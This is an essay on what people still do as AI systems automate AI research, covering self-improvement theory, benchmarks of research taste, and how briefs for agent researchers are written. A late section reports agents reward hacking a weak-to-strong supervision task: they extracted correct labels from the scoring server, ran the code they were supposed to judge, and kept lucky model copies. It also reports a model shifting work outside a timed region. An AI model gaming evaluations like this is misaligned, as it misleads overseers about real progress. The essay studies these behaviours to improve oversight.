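# The human role in directing and checking AI research when AI systems build their successors

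## What self-improving AI research is and what people still do in it

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and develop more capable AI systems, their successors, which then do the same. In its full form, no human takes part. The idea is old, but as Conitzer (2026) observes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, it stayed abstract and futuristic until recently. It became plausible once AI systems were good enough at programming, mathematics and research. No company has reached the full form. In late 2026, the leading companies have a partial version, in which AI systems write most of the code and run many of the experiments while people choose the problems, judge the results and approve new models.

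The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 distinguishes AI research and development (R&D) automation from recursive self-improvement. AI R&D automation is the growing delegation of research work to AI systems, and recursive self-improvement is the end point, where the process needs no human intervention.

Other writers use the term more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes any process in which AI contributes to AI research and the improved systems then contribute more, with full autonomy as the extreme case. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, places the world in the "early-to-middle stages" already, citing a finding by the evaluation group METR that AI capabilities advanced twice as fast in 2026 as in the previous year and a half. Much of this disagreement is about what the term means,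 but readers who mistake the loose usage for the strict one will wrongly conclude that people no longer have a part in the process.

Self-improvement is recursive when the gains from one cycle raise the capacity to make further gains. Neither a rising share of AI labour nor an improvement to a single component shows that this is happening. The term does not require one program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through people, automated tests, computers and AI agents (models that act with tools, see the outcome and act again). The presence of people does not break the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats closure as a property of the whole development process, and on its model closure can be high even with many people involved, provided that the process evaluates and absorbs the AI systems' contributions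 efficiently.

### I. J. Good's argument

The argument that such a loop would run away is sixty years old. I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
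2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those could design better ones again, and the result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. People therefore need never invent anything after the first such machine, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

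Step 3 is sounder than it looks. If people designed the first machine and it is a better designer than they are, it can improve on their design of the machine itself. Step 4 needs a further premise, that each gain in design skill is enough to overcome the difficulty of finding the next improvement. That difficulty may rise. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives the missing premise a mathematical form. Its model has a gain *g*, the part of the boost from better AI that survives the whole development pipeline; a delay *τ* before that boost returns as faster research; and a "frontier hardness" *σ*, the rate at which direct research productivity falls as capability advances. Whether the feedback is stable and how fast it shows depend on all three, none of which Good's definition specifies.

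*Dalek* (2026) summarises STOP, a 2024 system from Zelikman and colleagues. In a small experiment, they wrote an improver, a program that uses a language model to optimise other programs, and ran it on its own code. Over repeated rounds, mean performance rose when the model was GPT-4 and fell when it was a weaker one. The model itself never changed, so this is a long way from one AI building the next, but it does show that applying an improver to itself can make it worse as well as better.

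The condition in step 5 bears most directly on the human role. Good (1959) had put it differently in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". People would have to do that beforehand. The 1965 condition moves part of the work to the machine, which must explain how to control it. People then have a harder task than Good's wording suggests, because they have to tell whether the explanation is true.

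### The stages of AI research and who does them

Good also wrote that machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people have more imagination (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). The division of labour in 2026 is similar, but machines now do much more of the work that used to count as skilled.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits the research process into four stages: proposing and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. A company then has to decide what to train and what to release.

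Both people and AI systems come up with research ideas. According to AISI, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. AI systems can also be good at judging ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which they predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. AI systems have been less successful at inventing new techniques. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent leading models to find a new technique that would match the gains from a human-written paper they had never seen, about a method by which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts reached 15% of those gains, after thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This early result is based on one paper's technique,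 and the figure could be quite different for another. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports similar evidence from a much broader trial, in which agents wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks on topics that human laboratories had set. It supports the common view that agents are better at catching mistakes than at producing new insights.

Designing an experiment mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling data, and this is the work that AI has most clearly changed. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. As of May 2026, Claude, the company's model, had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but theirs includes scripts and experimental code, while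 the essay's covers only code that went into production. Neither figure measures how much of the thinking Claude does. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though according to the essay this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Agents also do much of the work of running experiments. According to AISI, they now execute code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, among other things. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it isolated the debugging flag responsible. That took about two hours, and a person would have needed an estimated two to three days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern".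 Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains that this means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's median researcher was by then spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents.

People again have a larger role in analysis. AI systems draw the charts and pick out patterns across runs, but AISI has people judging which results to pursue. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift human effort further in this direction, towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly.

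People have the largest role in deciding what to train and release. Anthropic's timeline places agents that build and train models by themselves under the date "20XX?". Company rules also depend on someone still being able to stop development. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), OpenAI's safety framework commits the company to halting further development if AI research becomes fully automated before the company has defined adequate safeguards.

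### How far people have stepped back

People can do more or less of the work at the same stage, and three terms describe how much. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews each change, as when an Anthropic engineer tells Claude what to write, reads the code and then merges it.

With a *human on the loop*, software scores the outcomes and a person audits them. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen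 the problem and written the scoring rubric. The main weakness, which the score did not capture, was that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

In a *closed loop* no person reviews anything. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system that *Dalek* also describes, comes close. An agent edits its own code to produce descendants, coding benchmarks test each change, and the program selects the next parents from an archive by their performance and number of descendants. People still wrote the benchmarks and started the run, so the loop is closed only within limits they set. The gains from such loops can also be small. *Dalek* cites a 2026 comparison of automatic changes to an agent's harness (the instructions, tools, memory and tests around the model) with simply giving the model more computation per task. On equal budgets, the automatic changes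 did not consistently perform better, and the improvements transferred poorly to new tasks.

A finer scale appeared in September 2026, when 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Part of their interest is economic: Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that they examine self-improvement as an answer to the rising cost of developing models. They sort systems into five levels by what the AI decides:

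| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Decides what the model learns next |
| 4 | Decides how the model adapts after deployment |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself |

The researchers placed 491 existing papers on this ladder. About three quarters fell at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. A high level does not imply large or rapid improvement, because the ladder records only who controls the process. A toy system that rewrites its own optimiser can therefore outrank agents that follow a human plan to speed up a leading model's training. The Rundown AI notes that sustained gains from one generation of models to the next remain an open problem. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots and other embodied agents, uses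 the scale more carefully, placing its own loop at the first three levels and explicitly not claiming Level 5.

Even at Level 5, people can still set objectives, protect the evaluations from tampering, grant access to resources and veto releases. A system could therefore do all the work of improvement while people kept authority over it. How well they could use that authority would depend on how much they understood of what they were approving.

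### Execution and judgment

Favaro and Clark's essay gives the clearest general account of how people and AI systems now divide the work. They mainly argue that AI systems have largely taken over execution but still have large gaps in judgment about goals. In engineering, people supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method. In research, Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Favaro and Clark compare this to the stages of a career. A junior employee fixes an export button that someone has reported as broken, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can do the first two kinds of work but is weak at the third.

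The evidence for the first half of the claim is strong where someone has fixed the measure of success in advance. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The evidence is weaker for open-ended work. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another Claude judged the work, and Anthropic, which sells Claude, published the result.

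Favaro and Clark argue that automating the rest of AI research matters even if people still choose the problems, because most progress in AI comes from incremental work, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Even if Claude never acquires research taste (the skill of judging which problems matter and which results to trust), a person who spends the day on direction alone can steer far more work than before. This argument seems right but incomplete, because each human misjudgment now also sends far more work in the wrong direction.

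What happens to the human role depends, in the essay, on which of three futures arrives.

In the first scenario, the trend stalls. More data and computing power might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or chips and electricity might run short. People still direct the research, each overseeing a hierarchy of AI agents. Favaro and Clark include this scenario for completeness and think it unlikely.

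They think the evidence points to the second future, in which efficiency gains compound and AI development becomes substantially automated, but people still set directions and judge results. People and AI systems would together build tools to verify that AI output can be trusted. Clark told Axios that organisations still "need to figure out" these tools (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*). The parts of the process that have not sped up would limit the pace of the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. Human code review has already become such a part at Anthropic.

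In the third future, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their successors, computing power determines the pace of progress, and most human effort moves to overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" that the AI systems run. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, describes much the same arrangement without the optimism. Piper says people end up reviewing reports and reading the results of experiments that AIs conducted, and that the companies intend to get there soon. According to Fortune, OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

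For now, people still do several jobs in a research project, in roughly this order. They choose the problem, then write down the goal, the measure of success and the limits on what the agents may do. While the agents work, people steer them and stop unpromising lines of work. When a result arrives, people have to establish whether it is true, even when the work is hard to follow and reviewers are losing the practice that taught them to review. All of this takes time from a limited number of people. Finally, people decide whether to train the successor and whether to release it.

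## Choosing problems and setting research priorities

Before any agent starts work, someone at an AI company decides what would count as progress, how to divide the company's compute (the computing power for training models and running experiments) among lines of work, and which ideas within each line deserve an experiment. Progress might mean a cheaper model, a model that scores higher in mathematics, or one that behaves well when it is not being monitored. Two companies with different definitions of progress can disagree about whether the same result was a success. Each team could use more compute, so giving a bigger share to one kind of training leaves less for another, or for safety research. Companies choose among individual ideas far more often than they make the other two decisions, and almost all the evidence on how well AI systems choose is about ideas.

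Outsiders can rarely see how a company divides its compute. Chan and colleagues want companies to track the split and governments to collect the figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. They worry, among other things, that automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. For instance, if a model hides its misbehaviour, researchers can't easily tell whether safety is improving. If they are right, a company that gives compute to the projects where its agents report the most progress could shift away from safety research without anyone deciding to.

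### Why choice matters more when execution is cheap

When coding an idea takes two weeks, a researcher thinks hard first about whether it is worth testing. AI agents remove that incentive to be selective. At Anthropic, writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time, but they still use compute, and people have to decide which experiments are worth that compute.

Suppose a team has compute for 100 experiments a month, and 5% of the ideas it tests help, so it gets five useful results. Faster coding agents might let it prepare 1,000 candidate experiments instead of 200, but it can still run only 100, so it still gets five. If it chooses better and 10% of the ideas it tests help, it gets ten, the same gain as doubling its compute.

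Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure this idea in *TasteVal*. They score a researcher, human or AI, by a compute multiplier, which is the compute an expert needs to reach a certain result divided by the compute the researcher needs to reach it. If an expert finishes at some score after 40 hours on a chip, and a model passes that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. This is only loosely comparable to having a bigger cluster. TasteVal allows one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same chip. Twice as many chips would let a team run more experiments at once, but would not give it more rounds of learning from the results.

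A company can also use compute to choose what to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, when it would otherwise have been idle. It read more widely and began to write down numerical predictions before the results came in. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with its experiments, at a 53% higher total cost. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no real effect.

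### Ranking ideas and setting the agenda

Researchers use "taste" to mean several abilities. Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish picking interesting problems, designing experiments, and interpreting results. The last two are fairly easy to test by giving someone a problem and seeing how far they get. Jaffe and Sherburn's test leaves out picking problems, and they list this omission among the reasons the test may overstate progress.

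*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds a similar division within what companies call direction-setting. Part of the job is judging which of two ideas is better by a given standard. This is a verification problem, and how well AI systems handle it depends on the quality of the checker. Formal proof checkers are the strongest, and a model's opinion of its own work is the weakest. But somebody must first choose what deserves evaluation at all, and a better checker does not help with that. We can call the first task the ranking question and the second the agenda question.

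A company whose models read web pages for users might have two proposals for making them ignore malicious instructions hidden in those pages. Deciding which proposal blocks more attacks on an agreed test is a ranking question. Agenda questions include whether that test resembles the attacks users actually meet, and whether the team should work this quarter on hidden instructions or on models that deceive their monitors. A team could answer every ranking question correctly for a year and still achieve little if it used unrealistic tests or worked on the wrong problems.

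Good researchers decide both what to work on and how to do it, often together, which is probably why people confuse the two decisions. Evaluations of AI systems unintentionally separate them, because a benchmark needs a standard, and whoever writes the standard has already settled part of the research agenda. Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Their own classification also takes the objective as given, as they point out, and doesn't record whether it is still the right one.

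Research priorities are also hard to judge in practice, because an agenda's value may take years to appear and nobody runs the rejected projects. When a chosen project succeeds, its backers cannot tell whether the one they turned down would have done better.

Researchers have tried several ways to assess AI systems' research taste. *TastyBench* (2025), by Parv Mahajan and two co-authors, used citations. It gave models summaries of pairs of papers and asked which would gather citations faster. The models did badly, but the team suspects that citations are a poor proxy for good taste. Peer review can assess open-ended work, and AI-written papers have passed it, including one by a system called Zochi in the main proceedings of a leading 2025 conference on language processing. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a newer method, shadow evaluation, in which researchers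 grade an AI system's attempt at questions they spent months on. It tests the choice of hypotheses, which fixed-score benchmarks leave out, and the graders know the subject unusually well. So far it covers five runs on two papers, and people still chose the questions.

### How well AI systems choose experiments

The best evidence on ranking comes from TasteVal, because it uses experiments to determine who was right. The person or model being tested acts as the Researcher and only describes experiments. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so that programming skill is not mistaken for taste. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and defending models against hostile prompts, and each has a clear numerical score. A run ends after 40 hours of use on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

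Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the field beforehand and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), though it refused one of the eight tasks. An average run with it cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

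The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final result, measured without regard to compute, has not accelerated in this way and has doubled roughly every 15 months since 2023. Models have become much quicker at matching an expert's final result, but have progressed beyond it more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure, because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them.

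They also had another model sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Some only tuned a known recipe, others combined known parts, and a few changed one of the parts. None contained a part that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, with 20% classified as tuning, 72% as combinations and 8% as changing a part. A task with forty hours and a fixed score seems to reward almost anyone, human or model, for recombining what already works.

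Real research problems rarely come with a score, so Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score for four of the tasks and told the models only that one existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the human experts never tried the harder version, so nobody knows how far their results would have fallen. In almost every run the models built their own test, and Opus 5.0 often assembled it from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to addressing the agenda question, although a person still chose the problem.

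Researchers can save resources by predicting what experiments will find and skipping those with obvious answers. In the 2025 experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, models sometimes beat experts at picking the better of two ideas. The models only had to rank the ideas, and benchmarks determined the right answer. Jaffe and Sherburn have since used 1,173 experiments from 120 runs to set a harder task, in which a model must predict an experiment's score from its description and the results so far. Always guessing that the score will not change gives an average error of about 0.61, relative to the usual size of a change in that run. Random variation in training and scoring makes it impossible to get the error below about 0.21. The best models have closed half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend holds, they will have closed 90% of it by late 2030,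 which is slow by the standards of the field.

### How well AI systems judge proposals

Most research proposals are never tested with an experiment, so someone has to judge them from the written proposal alone. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make these judgments in AI safety, where many questions have no clear measure of success.

The study began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each one, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 of the new proposals, three for each of 45 questions. A score of 1 meant a typical AI idea, and 5 meant one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. Four people scored each proposal independently, then discussed it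 in pairs and revised their scores.

The first scores were nearly useless as a guide to quality. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 68% by using only scores that researchers gave after a discussion and with strong confidence. They then kept only pairs of proposals that one such researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores matched the labels on 77% of these pairs, and the paper uses this figure as its estimate of human performance.

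The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 77% for the human level. None of the other 18 models did clearly better or worse than chance.

That figure is much less certain than it looks. On 92 pairs, luck typically shifts a coin-tosser's score by about five points either way, so anything between 40% and 60% is unremarkable. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if 19 people tossed coins for 92 independent pairs each, the luckiest would be expected to score about 60%. The human figure is uncertain too, because a different choice of which surplus pairs to drop could have put it anywhere from 70% to 82%. One piece of evidence against pure luck is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to think, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

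Some of the models' mistakes have identifiable causes. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the given question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. This bias looks like a side effect of training models to do what people ask. It makes them worse at judging research, because a good proposal sometimes shows that the question was the wrong one.

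Epoch AI, a research group studying AI progress, has run a broader test on its own work, which includes planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six models, and none met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

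Epoch's averages are of limited use here because most of what it tested is not priority-setting. The weaknesses graders saw in the research tasks are more relevant. Models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

### Agreement with experts and being right

Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments better than experts do by TasteVal's measure, while the best model on TASTE barely beats chance. These results are more compatible than they first appear, because the tests differ. In TasteVal, both the model and the expert find out within hours whether an idea worked and can try another, with the same budget. In TASTE, a model sees two descriptions once, neither of which is ever tried, and its answer counts as correct if a particular researcher agreed.

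How strongly that agreement shows that the model is right depends on how often the experts are right. If every pair has a true answer, each expert finds it with the same probability *q*, and experts err independently, then two experts agree, by both being right or both being wrong, with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². An agreement rate of 0.77 implies that *q* is about 0.87. On these assumptions, a perfect judge would score only 87% on TASTE, because it would be marked wrong wherever the label was mistaken.

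The assumption of independence overstates the experts' reliability. People who have read the same papers and learned from the same supervisors may share a false belief about which methods will still work on larger models. They would then agree with one another and all be wrong. A model that learned to predict their opinions perfectly would make the same mistakes and still pass as an expert. The labels also depend heavily on a few people, with one researcher supplying 38 of the 92.

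Recordings of the researchers' discussions help show what their labels reflect. About 17% of disagreements arose because someone misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different factual expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, which experiments could in principle settle. But 21% arose because researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Experiments can't settle how much importance should count, so a test meant to be about ranking proposals also depends on judgments about what the research agenda should be.

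A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* made a simpler objection, that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. Each researcher had only ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and 60 minutes to discuss them. A company deciding how to spend months of work would normally take longer, and with more time the experts might agree more or be right more often.

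TASTE is still useful to a company that wants a model to stand in for its researchers in sorting proposals, because it directly measures how often the model would sort them differently. But it cannot show whether the company would be better off using the model.

### Dividing the choice between people and AI systems

AI systems can produce ideas quickly and people are, for now, better at judging proposals, so the obvious arrangement is for AI to propose and people to rank. Baig and colleagues built TASTE this way, but the researchers ranked only proposals that AI had already filtered. For each question, Claude wrote 80 proposals, a model graded them and kept 20, and an agent picked three of those for the researchers, with some human feedback on variety. Some automatic filter was unavoidable, because four researchers each spent ten minutes on every proposal, and reading all 80 would have taken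 53 hours of their combined time for a single question. However, Claude Opus 4.6, the model that did the grading, later scored within the range of chance on TASTE itself.

To compensate, Baig and colleagues had the agent favour proposals that resembled ones people had already written. They judged that this raised quality but lowered novelty. The agent is more likely to reject an unusual idea at this stage, and the person who reviews the proposals at the end never learns that it existed. The surviving proposals were not outstanding either. Of 1,071 scores, almost half were a 1 or a 2, and only 20 were a 5.

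People can instead choose the problem and let AI systems choose the experiments, as Anthropic did in its project on weak supervisors. TasteVal suggests that the best models are now well suited to choosing experiments where the score is clean. If the problem is badly chosen, however, the agents' rising scores will give people a reason to continue with it. Someone has to keep asking whether the problem still deserves the compute, even when the work appears to be going well.

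A third option is to have AI systems screen people's ideas, so that compute goes to the ones most likely to work. Wen and colleagues' result makes this attractive for ideas that a benchmark can test. But a model that has learned from published results may well favour ideas that resemble past successes, and a low forecast can stop people from testing an idea, so they would not discover that the forecast was wrong. Screening is riskier still when human and AI proposals compete, because Epoch found that models prefer their own output. Hiding the author's name may not be enough if a model can recognise its own style. The bias towards whichever proposal comes first is easier to deal with, because researchers can ask twice with the order reversed and average the results.

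Whichever arrangement a company uses, it learns almost nothing about the ideas it turned down. It could use a few per cent of its compute to test randomly chosen rejected proposals and compare the results with those of the proposals it backed. This would show whether its people and models reject the right things, which no existing benchmark does. Most of the rejected proposals would fail, since many were bad, so the spending would be hard to defend in any given quarter. The comparison would also undervalue ideas that need years to produce results, for which judgment about the agenda matters most.

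## Writing the goal, the measure of success and the limits

Agents can work on a problem for days, but they work on the problem as written. A researcher can leave a lot unsaid when giving a project to a colleague, because the colleague knows what the team cares about and will ask before doing anything strange. Agents ask fewer questions and try many more approaches, so if the instructions can be read two ways, some agent will probably try both, and the version that scores higher will be kept.

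"Make the model less sycophantic" is a typical research problem (a sycophantic model agrees with users who are wrong), but it is too vague for a week of unattended experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, turned it into a brief for a team of Claude agents. They did the same for nine other alignment failures, which are ways in which a model behaves against its developers' intentions. Each brief had six parts:

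- The goal was one specific behaviour. For sycophancy, the model had to stop giving in to a user's stated belief when the belief was false.
- The score came from three to five public benchmarks that measured the behaviour in different ways. Agents knew the benchmarks' names and the model's starting scores, but never saw a test question.
- Correctness checks covered mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. If training made the model clearly worse at any of these, the method was out, whatever its score.
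- The held-out test was one more benchmark for the same behaviour. The briefing never mentioned it, and the operating system kept its data out of the agents' reach.
- The budget was about 30 minutes of training per method on one H200 chip. A whole run could last 48 hours.
- Training needed permission. A monitor, itself a Claude model, read the code and refused any method that used benchmark data, copied a more advanced model or had a larger model generate its training data. Approval covered only that exact code, so an agent that edited it had to ask again.

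Small choices in a brief can change what agents do. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and then takes a root. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third. An ordinary average gives it 60%, which would reward an agent for ignoring the hardest benchmark, while the geometric mean gives it zero. Without a cap on the budget, an agent could also raise its score by training for longer, and nobody would learn whether its idea was any better.

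### Weak models supervising strong ones

Anthropic's project of April 2026 shows what people have to build before agents can start. The agents worked on a problem from scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker judge can supervise a more capable system. People may one day have to train models that know more than they do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small, weak model in place of the person. It labelled examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to find a way to train a stronger model from those labels. In the main task, each label marked one of two chatbot answers as better.

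The score is the share of a performance gap that a method closes:

score = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the weak teacher (the floor) were right 60% of the time and the strong model trained on correct answers (the ceiling) were right 80% of the time, a method that reached 64.6% would score 0.23, and one that reached 79.4% would score 0.97. A method that left the strong model less accurate than its teacher would score below zero.

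Dividing by the gap puts different datasets on one scale, but it also magnifies the effect of luck. One lucky percentage point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the score when the gap is 20 points, and 0.5 when the gap is two. Wen and colleagues picked two open models with a large gap between them, both small enough that a training run takes under two hours.

Two researchers got the human score of 23% by spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 got 97% after working in parallel for five days. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because they could invent new methods and get results from the scoring server as often as they liked, while the researchers were adjusting known methods. Over hundreds of hours, the agents were partly tuning their methods to the test.

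Results on fresh data are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse.

Besides supplying the question, people chose the two models, built three datasets with separate training and test portions, and wrote the baseline methods. They set up an isolated computing environment for each agent, with the correct answers removed, and a remote server for scoring. They kept the logs elsewhere so agents could not delete them by accident. They also removed patterns that might reveal answers, for instance by making right and wrong solutions equally common at every level of difficulty in the coding data.

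The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start from, such as reweighting the data or using tools that examine a model's internals. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on the same few approaches and finished at almost three times the human score instead of four. More detailed guidance made things worse. When the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps, agents rushed into full experiments without first running a small test of the assumption behind them. A brief seems to work best when it defines success strictly but leaves the method mostly to the agents.

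### How the agents gamed the score

Even with this preparation, the agents found ways to score well without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and always chose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and saw whether they worked. Some trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random settings, kept the copy that scored best by luck and built the next round on it.

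The cleverest trick was to get correct labels from the scoring server. For each of the five examples they were least sure of, agents submitted their predictions twice with only that answer changed, and the higher-scoring version had the correct label.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They caught and disqualified the entries that used them, but when they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around it. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten across hundreds of hours of work, which is too few to be practical. With looser limits, agents rationed their submissions and still used the same tricks.

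### Why the result did not transfer cleanly

The team then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the best and list its score as 0.78.

The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, partly from the strong model's preference between the two answers before any training. On Anthropic's production data, these preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they measured the preferences badly, because they asked the model to pick A or B without letting it reason first. One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence that such methods cannot transfer.

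Still, the brief gave the agents no reason to look for a method that would. They were scored on two small models and one kind of data, and they found methods that exploited the peculiarities of both. Wen and colleagues recommend giving agents several datasets and subject areas during the search, then testing the best methods on data not used in the search. They also point out that the score left out things a production team cares about, such as whether a method uses hardware efficiently and fits the company's existing systems.

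### Two comparisons

The code-speed test that Anthropic gives each new Claude model needs a much shorter brief, because the goal and the score are the same. If the original training run took an hour, Claude's 3x speedup in May 2025 would cut it to 20 minutes, and its 52x speedup in April 2026 would cut it to about 70 seconds. A skilled person's 4x speedup would cut it to 15 minutes.

The measure suits agents because a timer gives an exact result within minutes, and the team wants faster code. But a timer can give a misleading result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that in a separate speed task with known flaws, Claude Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of its work outside the timed part of the program. The 52x figure also covers one small piece of code that people had chosen, so it doesn't show a company which piece of its own code is worth speeding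 up.

The study by Chen and colleagues falls between the other two in how easily success can be measured. Most safety problems have no measure as simple as a timer, but the ten failures they picked already had public benchmarks. For all ten, the agents' best method improved the small model they trained, which also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

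Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a method for one of the failures. For all seven failures the researchers covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was uneven, however, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

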